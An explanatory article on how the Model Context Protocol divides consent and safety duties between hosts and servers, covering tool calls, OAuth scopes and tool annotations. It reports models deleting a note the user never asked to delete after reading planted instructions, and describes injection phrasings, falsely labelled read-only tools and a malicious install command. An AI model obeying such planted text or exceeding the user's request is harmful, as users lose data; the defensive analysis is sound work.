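# How the Model Context Protocol divides consent and safety duties between hosts and servers

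## What happens when a model calls a tool through the protocol?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs and data. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to turn some of that text into actions, such as reading a calendar or deleting a file. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each data source. With MCP, a developer can connect a service once and offer it to any application that supports the protocol. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released MCP as open source on 25 November 2024, and its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) names David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers as the protocol's creators.

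Anthropic no longer owns the protocol. In December 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced its move to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. The foundation's board decides on investments and on which projects to admit, while the protocol's maintainers still control its technical direction. Under the protocol's governance rules, six core maintainers vote on proposed changes, two lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky) can veto them, and no company holds a reserved seat. The maintainers write the specification, but the developers of each application and server decide how closely to follow it.

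Use of the protocol has grown quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits (SDKs, the libraries developers use to build MCP software) in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. But tool calls have also increased. Calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change something in the world rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

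The specification has had five dated revisions, starting with the original of 5 November 2024. The Model Context Protocol revision of March 2025 added tool annotations, which are optional labels describing a tool's behaviour. The June 2025 revision added elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question, and the November 2025 revision let servers use such questions to send the user to a web address. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* explains that the current revision, of 28 July 2026, made the protocol stateless, so every request now carries all the information a server needs to process it.

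### Host, client and server

The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. A server is a program that offers tools and data to hosts. A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. In the official overview's example (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when a user connects it to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when the user adds a server for local files.

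People often use "client" for the whole application, as *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) notes. Anthropic's own release announcement did this too. Keeping the two terms separate is useful because the specification addresses some rules to clients and others to applications.

A server can run on the user's machine or remotely. A local server runs with the permissions of the user's account, as *Detecting Shadow AI* notes, so a file-deleting tool on it can in principle delete any file the user could.

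The host also sees more of the interaction than the servers do. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, the full conversation stays with the host, each server receives only the information it needs, and servers should not be able to see into one another. According to the same page, the designers left coordination, security policy and consent to the host application because they wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build".

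### The life of one call

A server that keeps a user's notes might offer two tools, `list_notes`, which returns the titles, and `delete_note`, which permanently removes a note. `delete_note` is a destructive tool, meaning one that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test server of this kind to study how hosts and servers handle such calls. Suppose the user types a request to list the notes and delete the one titled "old draft".

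Before the model can work with the notes, the host's client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a plain-language description, a schema for its arguments (for `delete_note`, a title) and any tool annotations the server's author supplied. The host merges these entries with the tools from its other servers and gives the model the combined list.

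The model now reads the user's request alongside the list and chooses a tool. The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without the user naming one. The model outputs a short piece of structured text with the name `list_notes`. No tool has run yet. The host extracts the call from the model's output and passes it to the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request. The server returns the titles, and the host adds them to the text that the model reads next.

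With the titles in view, the model makes a new choice, and the client sends a second request, which looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_note",
    "arguments": { "title": "old draft" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
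    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments, removes the note and returns a result marked as a success or failure. The model reads the result and tells the user that the note is gone.

The request includes the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version and the features that the client supports. It normally identifies the client too. The protocol has no standard field for the host to report that a person approved the deletion, so the server can receive the same request whether or not anyone reviewed it.

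### Where a person could be asked

A person can stop the deletion at two points. The first is in the host, after the model has chosen `delete_note` and before the client sends anything. Here the host can include an approval step, in which it displays the tool's name and arguments and holds the call until the person allows or refuses it. When Yao and colleagues ran the coding agents Crush and Codex CLI interactively against their test server, both agents showed a dialog at this point, and cancelling it kept the call from reaching the server.

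The Model Context Protocol's guide to server concepts lists several ways for an application to give users control, including approval dialogs, settings that approve certain safe operations in advance, and logs of what the tools did. A log can help a user find out later that a tool deleted a note, but it doesn't prevent the deletion.

The other point is in the server, after the request arrives and before the code deletes the note. The server has no window of its own on the user's screen, so within the protocol it depends on elicitation. It returns a question instead of a result, the host shows the question to the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. This works only if the client has declared support for elicitation, as it does in the request above. The database company Supabase plans to use elicitation this way. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's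 release post for the July 2026 revision, Supabase's head of product describes tools that confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data.

Different information is available at the two points. A prompt from the host can show the deletion next to the user's words, because the host has the conversation. A warning that forty other people share the note, or that no backup exists, may only be possible from the server, where the notes are kept.

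Some servers have a delete tool that runs only if the call includes an argument such as `confirm=true`. The model fills in the arguments, so it can supply this one without asking anyone. Yao and colleagues do not count such a flag as human confirmation, because the decision has to come from outside the model.

### How honest software produces a call nobody wanted

A missing approval step matters mainly because the model may not do what the user meant. This commonly happens in two ways, even when the host and the server both work as their developers intended.

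In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately plants instructions in content that the model will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need to break into the host or the server, only to get text into a place the model will look, such as a shared note. The attack works because the user's request and the attacker's text reach the model in the same stream. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that a model reads tool descriptions and the contents of data sources as trusted context before it writes the arguments for its next call.

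Yao and colleagues tested this with the notes server. The user asked to delete only "old draft", but the output of `list_notes` contained the note titles followed by an instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The researchers worded the instruction in four ways. The first posed as a remark from the account's owner, who called the note a stale duplicate and claimed to have already confirmed the deletion. The second was a supposedly routine, pre-approved housekeeping rule. The third imitated an error message that blocked the tidying until the note was deleted. The fourth reused a standard attack text from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Four of the five low-cost models they tested deleted the tax records in at least some runs.

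In those runs the server returned the text in its list, and the hosts forwarded a well-formed call to a real tool. Checking the arguments would not have helped, because "tax records 2025" is a valid title.

A model can misread a task without any attacker being involved. If a user asks it to clear out old drafts, it may delete a note called "draft will" because it takes the note for a leftover. It may also mix up two similar titles, or keep tidying after it has finished the part the user cared about. The resulting request has the same form as one the user wanted or one produced by an injection, so the server can't tell them apart from the request alone, though a person who sees the title before the deletion often can.

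A malicious server poses a different problem, because its operator might describe `delete_note` as read-only or write a `list_notes` that erases the notes it lists. A confirmation check inside that server gives no protection, since the operator it should guard against would have to write it. A prompt in the host still lets the user refuse, but the user may be relying on a false description. The specification addresses this danger with its rule that clients distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. Yao and colleagues assume that both the host and the server are honest, so their figures describe how often a mistake or a planted instruction could get through, not the harm from malicious servers.

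The two problems can overlap, because a dishonest operator can put an injection into a tool's description, which the model reads before any tool runs. The difference matters mostly for the remedy, since a check in the server can still catch the deletion if a third party planted the text.

### When the question cannot reach the user

Suppose the author of the notes server adds such a check, so that `delete_note` asks the user through elicitation before it deletes anything. A user then connects the server to a host that doesn't support elicitation. Under the July 2026 revision, the client lists its capabilities in every request, so the server can detect this. The author has to decide in advance what the tool does in that case.

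When the host cannot relay a server's confirmation request to the user, a fail-open tool runs anyway, while a fail-closed tool does not run. Yao and colleagues observe that the specification does not settle which a server should do. They describe a database server in the official MCP registry with a tool that drops an entire database. The tool requests confirmation if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs without it.

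Some server authors let a tool fail open because they expect the host to prompt before destructive calls, and a second prompt would only annoy the user. But the server cannot check whether the host prompted. If the host did not, a tool that fails open runs the call with no safeguard.

A fail-closed check can also block actions that the user wants. Yao and colleagues added one to the notes server and connected the server to software built with the OpenAI Agents SDK. The SDK did not declare support for elicitation in its default setup, so the tool did not delete "old draft", even though the user had plainly asked for the deletion. The same would happen on a host that had shown the user a dialog and received a yes, because there is no standard way to include that answer in the request to the server.

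## Whom does the specification oblige to obtain consent?

The opening page of the specification says that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives the word its technical meaning only in capitals. The developer of a notes server therefore can't safely assume that every host is bound by the rule, leave `delete_note` unguarded, and trust that a person has approved each deletion.

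### What "must" means in lower case

Many technical standards use a fixed vocabulary for requirements, which Scott Bradner wrote down in 1997 for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Bradner and Leiba (2017) define MUST as an absolute requirement and SHOULD as a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) limited these meanings to words in capitals. The Model Context Protocol's opening page adopts the same convention, giving the key words their defined meaning "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals".

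The consent sentence is therefore not a MUST, though it still has some force. The IETF's 2017 change also states that "normative text does not require the use of these key words", so a standard can impose a requirement in ordinary English. A developer whose host never asks the user for consent violates a principle the maintainers stated plainly, but not a requirement in the defined sense.

The rest of the opening page favours this weaker reading. The consent sentence appears under "Key Principles", where every "must" and "should" is in lower case. One of these principles places a duty on users, who "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Capitalised keywords return only in the implementation guidelines below, where the maintainers concede that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and write that implementors SHOULD build consent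 and authorization flows into their applications.

A server can enforce the rules only against faults it can detect in a request. Under the base protocol rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, a server MUST reject a request without a protocol version as malformed. A request that no user approved still has every required field, so the server has no grounds to reject it.

The Model Context Protocol's tools page states its consent rules with SHOULD, which is weaker than MUST. A "human in the loop" SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts "for operations". Further down, clients SHOULD ask for confirmation on "sensitive operations", but the page does not define that term, so a host developer can decide that deleting a note is not sensitive. The design of the interface is also left open, because the protocol "does not mandate any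 specific user interaction model".

On the opening page, clients "should" distrust annotations, in lower case, and on the tools page this becomes a capitalised MUST. The consent requirement instead weakens, from a lower-case "must" to a capitalised SHOULD. At least one outside developer also reads the consent rule as a SHOULD. agent-sh's *MCP-005*, a rule in an automated configuration checker, rates a tool without user consent as high severity but gives the requirement the level SHOULD. Its example of a correct definition for a file-deleting tool adds a `requiresApproval` field, which the specification does not list among a tool's fields.

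The wording has barely changed since the protocol's release. The first revision's opening page already had the consent sentence and the caveat about enforcement. That revision's tools page had the same recommendation that a human SHOULD be in the loop (Model Context Protocol, 2024), and the November 2025 revision kept that recommendation (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The maintainers later changed the text around the rule, adding the sentence about distrusting annotations and removing a set of controls on sampling, which lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* page of November 2025 still included the statement that users "must explicitly approve" sampling requests, but the July 2026 revision deprecates the feature.

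That revision appears to keep the consent sentence. The maintainers locked the release candidate on 21 May 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and the Model Context Protocol's draft opening page still had the sentence on 14 July. The protocol's list of changes has no entry on consent to tool calls.

### Which duties fall on which side

The table lists the main duties around a tool call and the strength of each. The specification assigns some to the "application" and others to the "client", but in practice the host's developer has to meet both sets.

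| Who | Duty | Strength | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool | "must", lower case | Opening page |
| Host | Obtain explicit consent before exposing user data to a server | "must", lower case | Opening page |
| Application | Show which tools the model can use and when it uses one | SHOULD | Tools page |
| Application | Present confirmation prompts for operations | SHOULD | Tools page |
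| Client | Ask for confirmation on sensitive operations | SHOULD | Tools page |
| Client | Show a tool's inputs to the user before the call | SHOULD | Tools page |
| Client | Validate results before the model reads them | SHOULD | Tools page |
| Client | Keep logs of tool use | SHOULD | Tools page |
| Client | Distrust annotations unless the server is trusted | MUST | Tools page |
| Client with one-click installation | Show the exact command for a local server and get approval | MUST | Security guidance |
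| Server | Validate all inputs | MUST | Tools page |
| Server | Implement proper access controls | MUST | Tools page |
| Server | Limit the rate of calls | MUST | Tools page |
| Server | Sanitise outputs | MUST | Tools page |
| Proxy server with one fixed identity | Get the user's consent for each newly registered client | MUST | Authorization pages |

Server authors have firmer duties than host developers, but none of the four general server duties involves asking the user about a call. Those duties would also do little against the planted instruction in Yao and colleagues' notes experiment. The title "tax records 2025" is valid input, and the call passes access control because the user owns the note. A rate limit would slow a mass deletion but would not stop the deletion of a single note.

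Sanitising outputs comes closest to preventing the deletion, since the instruction arrived in the output of `list_notes`. But the tools page gives no method for sanitising, and a server that stores free text cannot easily distinguish a planted instruction from an odd note. A developer could implement all four duties in good faith, and the server could still delete the tax records.

If the host had shown the inputs, the user would have seen the title "tax records 2025". The tools page justifies this duty as a way to prevent data from leaking out through the arguments, but showing the inputs also helps with deletions, provided that the host waits for the user's answer.

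### Consent to install a server

The confusion about who must ask for consent arises partly because "consent" can mean agreeing to install a server, give it access to an account, or allow a single call. A user can agree to one of these without agreeing to the others.

Installing a local server means running someone else's code on the user's machine. Some applications let users install one with a single click on a link. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, warned that such a link can contain a harmful command, which the application may run without showing it to anyone. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* page gives the example of a startup command that launches a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key, a file used to log in to other machines.

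Under Delimarsky's proposal, now final, a client that offers one-click installation MUST show the whole command with its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and install the server only after the user approves the command. Visual Studio Code and the code editor Cursor already had such dialogs. The rule does not cover a user who pastes a command into a configuration file by hand. Delimarsky also acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command despite the warning.

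The user consents to running the program without being told what the server's tools do. The dialog shows a command rather than a list of tools, and the tools page allows a server's list to change. Someone who installed a notes server when it could only list notes may later find that it can delete them.

Delimarsky notes that the installation rule governs how clients behave and leaves the protocol's messages unchanged. The protocol can't enforce this rule or the one about asking before a call, but the maintainers still wrote MUST for installation. The lack of enforcement therefore can't fully explain why asking before a call is only a SHOULD. Frequency may be part of the reason, since a user installs a server once but may set off hundreds of calls.

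### Consent to access an account

A remote server often needs permission to use an account, such as the one that holds the user's notes on a company's website. The protocol relies on OAuth for this, a standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without sharing their password. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page, the client first sends a request without credentials, and the server refuses it and indicates where to get them. The client then opens the user's browser at an authorization server, where the user can approve access. The authorization server issues a token, which the client attaches to every later request.

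Each token has scopes, which are labels for what its holder may do, such as `files:read` or `files:write`. The authorization server, which may be run by the MCP server's operator or a separate organisation, collects the consent. The host mainly requests the scopes and opens the browser.

A scope covers a type of action while the token is valid. If the notes server had a scope called `notes:write`, a user who granted it would authorise the deletion of both "old draft" and "tax records 2025". The server would check the token on each call, as the specification requires, and find it valid both times.

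Refusing a scope can protect the user more reliably. The tools page allows a server to list only the tools that the token's scopes permit, so if a user grants only read access, the server might leave `delete_note` off the list. If the model still tried to call it, a server with proper access controls would refuse.

A server can also use scopes to have the user asked for approval before a particular action. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server SHOULD return an error that names the missing scope, and a client acting for a user SHOULD then request a new token. The notes server's developer could give deletion its own scope, so that the first attempt to delete anything would send the user to the browser. But that approval would cover deletion in general, and the next deletion would go through on the same token.

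Permissions also tend to build up. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that clients should keep the scopes they already requested when they ask for more. Clients can also use refresh tokens to renew access during long tasks. Tabata notes that an agent may keep working long after the user's first interaction with it. By then the user may have forgotten what the token allows.

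Clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need, but if a server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance justifies this on the grounds that general-purpose clients usually lack the specialist knowledge to choose, and that requesting every scope lets the authorization server and the user decide which to grant. The same guidance warns that users may abandon a consent dialog that lists too many scopes.

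Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that communicate with the client through a local process SHOULD NOT use MCP's OAuth procedure and should instead take their credentials from the environment they run in. So for many local servers, installing the server is the only consent the user gives before the first call.

A server must sometimes obtain the user's consent itself. A proxy server connects many clients to an outside service and may use one fixed identity with that service. After a user has approved the proxy once, the outside service may store a cookie and skip its consent screen next time. An attacker can register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the cookie causes the service to skip the consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account.

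To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) page requires such proxies to obtain consent for each client that registers itself. Under the security guidance, the proxy's own consent page MUST name the client and show the requested scopes.

An employer can also make the decision instead of the user. Descope, which sells identity software, describes an official extension in which a company's identity system controls which clients can reach which servers on behalf of which employees. An employee's access to a server may then depend on a policy someone else set, which is even weaker evidence of whether the employee wanted a given note deleted.

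### Consent to a single call

Approving an installation or a scope does not distinguish between the two notes. Only consent to the call itself can, because it covers a particular tool with particular arguments. The host collects this consent through an approval step, which the capitalised text recommends but does not require.

Even the lower-case rule is ambiguous. Consent "before invoking any tool" could mean a new approval for every call, or one approval per tool that covers all later calls. A host that lets the user choose "always allow" for `delete_note` could claim to satisfy the second reading. The tools page's wording about a human with "the ability to deny" calls is looser still, because a user may have that ability in a settings menu without being asked at the time of the call. The maintainers' guide to server concepts suggests approving some safe operations in advance, which fits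 poorly with requiring approval for every call.

Tool calls do not always start with the model. Under an extension called MCP Apps, a server can supply an interactive page, such as a form, which the host displays in the conversation. According to the Model Context Protocol project's release-candidate post (2026), actions from these pages go through "the same audit and consent path" as direct tool calls. A delete button on a server's page therefore gets whatever check the host applies to direct tool calls. If the host doesn't ask the user before model-initiated deletions, this rule doesn't require it to ask when the deletion comes from a page.

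There may also be no user available to give consent. The authorization rules provide for clients that act on their own behalf, using credentials that belong to the software rather than to a person. A scheduled program that tidies a company's shared notes overnight could work this way. Such a program cannot get explicit user consent before every call unless someone gave it in advance or is on duty to answer.

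### What the host knows and what the server knows

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* page makes the host responsible for enforcing consent. The main argument for this is that the host is in the best position to ask the user, because it has the screen and the conversation. It also puts all the questions in one place, whereas a user with ten servers would otherwise face ten different styles of dialog. And the host can stop a call to a dishonest server, which can't be relied on to check its own actions.

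The host's view across servers matters most when an attack starts in one server and ends in another. Suppose a mail server returns a message with a planted instruction to delete the tax records, and the model then calls `delete_note` on the notes server. The mail server is not notified of the deletion, and the notes server receives an ordinary request. Only the host has both the message and the call. To give the notes server the same view, the host would have to send it the user's mail, which would expose private data to another company and break the design principle that servers should not read the whole conversation.

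These are good reasons for showing the question in the host, but the host may lack the information needed to write it, because a call's effects depend on the server's code and data. For example, the tools page includes a tool named `execute_sql`, which runs a database query that the model supplies. A host can display the query word for word, but whether it will change three rows or three million depends on the contents of the database, which the host does not have. Similarly, the host can show a request to delete a note called "tax records 2025", but the server has the information about whether deleted notes go to a recycle bin and whether two notes share that title.

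A good question about the tax records would need both kinds of information. The user might read that they asked to delete "old draft", that the model is now trying to delete "tax records 2025" after reading the notes list, that the deletion is permanent and that forty other people use the note. The host can supply the user's request and what the model read, while the server can supply the facts about the note. The user may not realise how much is at stake if only the host asks, and may get an accurate warning about the note but no sign that the request came from planted text if only the server does.

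The protocol lets the two sides share some of this information. A server can state in a tool's description that deletion is permanent, and the host can repeat this in its dialog if it trusts the server. But a description applies to every use of the tool, so it cannot include how many people share a particular note. The server can return such details in the result of an earlier call, though the host would have to pick them out of text meant for the model. The server can also put them in an elicitation if the client supports elicitation.

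Servers receive little information about consent, because a request has no standard field for the user's approval. A request usually includes the client's name and version, but the client reports these itself and the protocol does not verify them. Under the Model Context Protocol's base rules, servers SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions. So even a server developer who knows that one host always asks before a deletion and another never does has no safe way to treat their requests differently.

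## What do tool annotations say, and why are hosts told to distrust them?

Before a host decides whether to ask the user about a call, it needs some way to tell `delete_note` from `list_notes`. A person can usually tell from the names, but a program needs a label in a fixed format. Tool annotations provide one, and they reach the host with the tool list, before the model calls anything. An honest author might describe `delete_note` like this:

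```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Permanently deletes the note with the given title.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "title": { "type": "string" } }
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

### The four hints and their defaults

The schema reference for the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision defines four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour, each with a default that applies when the server leaves it out. A fifth annotation, `title`, only gives the tool a display name.

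| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (when false, it only adds things) | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open set of outside entities, such as the web | true |

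Under the schema, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only when a tool is not read-only. By default, a tool counts as destructive unless its server sets `readOnlyHint` to true or `destructiveHint` to false. A host that follows the defaults must therefore treat a `list_notes` tool with no annotations as if it might delete the notes. An `add_note` tool also counts as destructive if its author sets only `readOnlyHint` to false, which can surprise even a careful author.

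The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the official SDK page that documents the hints for C# programmers, defines read-only tools narrowly, as those that do not create, update or delete data in any system. A `list_notes` tool that also recorded when the user last opened each note would not qualify, though few users would object to it.

"Destructive" is harder to define, because the schema contrasts it with "additive". A payment adds a transaction to a ledger and overwrites nothing, so a developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false for a `send_payment` tool, or for a tool that sends email. Neither action is easy to undo, and both are destructive in the wider sense that matters for consent. A host that asks the user only about tools with `destructiveHint` set to true would run both without asking.

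`idempotentHint` mainly concerns retries. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice, never receives the acknowledgement, and pays again. Deleting a note by title twice is usually harmless, because the second call finds nothing to delete unless another note has the same title. The hint is only a general statement that repeating a call is safe. It doesn't supply an idempotency key, an identifier that would let the server recognise the second payment as a repeat of the first.

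The Model Context Protocol project's March 2026 post on annotations says that three of the hints mostly help a client decide whether to ask before a call, while `openWorldHint` also concerns what the tool's output may contain. The schema's examples are web search for an open world and a memory tool for a closed one. A notes server resembles a memory tool, so its author could reasonably label `list_notes` as closed. Yet in Yao and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to delete the tax records arrived in the output of `list_notes`. The maintainers acknowledge that what counts as "external" depends on where the server runs, and they advise clients to treat anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

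Like a tool's description, the hints apply to every call, so those on `delete_note` can't help anyone identify a wrong deletion. A tool such as `execute_sql` may read a table or drop it depending on the query, so its hints have to cover the worst case to be accurate.

### What a host may do with a label

The maintainers' post gives an example of how a client might use each hint. A client may skip the confirmation dialog when `readOnlyHint` is true, show a warning when `destructiveHint` is true, retry a failed call when `idempotentHint` is true, and scrutinise the output when `openWorldHint` is true. The table applies these examples to the two notes tools and a payment tool. The specification does not state what a host should assume after disregarding a label, so the last column uses the defaults.

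| Tool and its labels | From a trusted server | From an untrusted server |
|---|---|---|
| `list_notes`: read-only | Run it without asking | Ask, as for a tool with no labels |
| `delete_note`: not read-only, destructive | Ask, with a warning | Ask, with a warning |
| `send_payment`: not read-only, not destructive, not idempotent, open-world | Ask because it changes something, or run it if the host asks only about destructive tools; do not retry automatically | Ask, with a warning; do not retry automatically |
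| Any tool with no labels | Ask, with a warning | Ask, with a warning |

Whether the host trusts the server makes no difference for `delete_note`, because the host would treat the tool the same way without its label. Trust matters for `list_notes` and may matter for `send_payment`, because a host that believes their labels can be less careful with them.

### The dispute over labels nobody can check

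MCP Blog (2026) attributes the proposal for annotations to Basil Hosmer of Anthropic. According to the maintainers, Justin Spahr-Summers responded during the review by raising a problem that applies to any annotation. He thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered how a client "makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable".

The person who writes a tool's code also writes its label, so a malicious operator can falsely label a tool read-only. If the host then skips its confirmation dialog, the user never gets the chance to refuse, which makes the false label more harmful than no label.

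Hosmer took a stricter position than Spahr-Summers's question implied, arguing that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the display title. The reviewers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to treat hints as untrusted by default. This didn't really answer Spahr-Summers's question, because each host's developer still had to decide how much weight the client should give hints, based on the information it had about the server.

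The compromise survives in two differently worded rules. On the tools page of the Model Context Protocol's current revision, clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Under the schema, clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers, and *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a protocol page for TypeScript programmers, repeats this. An outsider can more easily test whether a client follows the schema's rule, because it concerns what the client does rather than what it considers, but its "should" is in lower case, unlike the tools page's "MUST".

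### What makes a server trusted

Both rules depend on what counts as a "trusted server", but the specification gives no test for this. It doesn't say whether the user, the host's developer or an employer decides, what evidence they need, or whether the decision expires.

According to the maintainers, a company that runs its own servers behind its own login has good reason to base its policies on those servers' annotations, but for someone who installs an unknown server from the internet, the annotations are informational at best. The maintainers report, however, that most clients in March 2026 trusted any server the user had installed and made no finer distinction.

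Under that practice, the distrust rule almost never applies. A host receives annotations only from servers that someone has connected to it. If connecting a server makes it trusted, then every annotation the host receives counts as coming from a trusted server, even if the server is malicious.

A user's decision to install a server is also poor evidence that its labels are accurate, because the installation dialog shows a startup command rather than the tools and their labels. The labels can also change later. A user who approved the command in March may be relying in June on a `readOnlyHint` that was added after they approved it.

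An honest author can also mislabel a tool by mistake. Suppose the notes server's author makes `list_notes` delete expired notes whenever it runs, but forgets to change the label. The author meant no harm, but the host will still skip the dialog for a tool that deletes notes. A useful test of trust would have to cover the author's care as well as their intentions.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, lists how annotations, trust and human review interact among its open questions, alongside several proposals for new annotations.

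### Whether distrust should run in one direction only

A host could arguably accept labels that call for more caution from any server, and accept labels that call for less only from servers it trusts. If an untrusted server wrongly marks a tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary dialog, but if it wrongly marks a tool as read-only, the user may lose data without seeing any dialog.

One way to make this precise is to give each treatment a number: 0 for running the call, 1 for asking, and 2 for asking with a warning. Let *b* be the host's baseline for a tool with no labels, and *l* the level that the server's labels suggest. For an untrusted server, the host applies whichever is higher:

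caution = max(*b*, *l*)

No label can push the result below *b*, so a dishonest operator gains nothing by lying. An honest operator can still push it up.

The maintainers partly agree with this view. In their post, they note that `readOnlyHint` from an untrusted server is not actionable, because skipping a dialog makes sense only if the client believes the hint. They don't add that a warning might be worth acting on even if the client doesn't trust the server. Read literally, the schema's advice forbids that too, since showing a dialog because of a label is a decision about tool use.

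Whether the disagreement affects what a host does depends on the baseline. A host that follows the protocol's defaults treats every unlabelled tool as destructive, so its *b* is already 2 and the formula always returns 2. That host behaves the same way under the one-way rule as under the schema's advice. All four hints default to the cautious value, so an explicit warning has the same effect as leaving the hint out. A label can only make such a host less cautious, which is when the host needs to trust the server.

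Many hosts may not be in that position, because the maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults. Suppose a host runs unlabelled tools without asking, so its *b* is 0. Under the one-way rule, an honest `destructiveHint` on `delete_note` brings up a dialog, and the user can stop the deletion of the tax records. Under the schema's advice, the host would discard the label because it has no reason to trust the server. The deletion would go ahead, so advice meant to protect the user would make them less safe. A narrower version, telling clients never to *relax* a check because of an untrusted label, would keep the dishonest operator from using labels to avoid checks while still letting the honest one warn the user.

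The one-way rule is limited too, because it doesn't protect against a malicious server, whose operator will leave the warning out. It helps only when the server is honest and the model has made a mistake or followed a planted instruction, although Yao and colleagues' experiment shows that those cases matter.

Unneeded dialogs also cause problems. If an author marks every tool as destructive, users will have to click through dialogs for harmless calls, and a program running overnight may stop at a question that nobody is there to answer. If a host shows warnings for only some tools, users may take a missing warning as a sign of safety, and a dishonest operator would then benefit from leaving the label off. These are reasons to set a cautious baseline, but they don't seem strong enough to justify ignoring an honest warning.

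Labels that lower caution remain the harder problem. The maintainers suggest asking whether any new annotation is a hint or a contract, and they count it as a contract if its usefulness depends on its being true. By that test, `readOnlyHint` looks like a contract whenever a client uses it to skip a confirmation dialog, since a wrong value removes the check that might have exposed the error. In the same post, the maintainers give skipping the dialog as the example behaviour for this hint, and they say annotations are most commonly used to drive confirmation prompts.

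They advise client developers to base safety guarantees on deterministic controls, such as network restrictions or a sandbox, which confines a program to resources it has permission to use. If the service that stores the notes gives the server read-only access, that restriction prevents `list_notes` from deleting them, however the tool is labeled.

### How often servers label their tools

The maintainers observe that making annotations optional kept the work low for server authors. It also left coverage uneven, and a host can't act on annotations that a server doesn't provide. The maintainers attribute the uneven coverage partly to a split among the protocol's users. Developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more annotations than the protocol has.

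Trofimov and Novikov measured annotation coverage in the protocol's official registry, a public list of servers. On 27 July 2026 the registry listed 18,688 distinct servers, and 9,234 of them had a remote address. The researchers sent each of these 9,234 a `tools/list` request without logging in. More than 4,300 failed to connect, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, 98,291 in total. For each tool, the researchers recorded whether the server had set each hint to true, set it to false or left it out.

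One publisher, listed in the registry as pipeworx-io, distorts the totals. It runs 1,274 of the responding servers and supplies 45% of the tools, and all of its tools have every hint filled in.

| Share of tools | All servers | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
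| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The second column better shows what tool authors in general do, and nearly half of the tools in it have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov caution that the presence of a label is little evidence that anyone chose its value. The most common combination in the full data is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which covers 39.9% of tools. This combination is the largest publisher's template, and excluding that publisher lowers the share to 7.3%.

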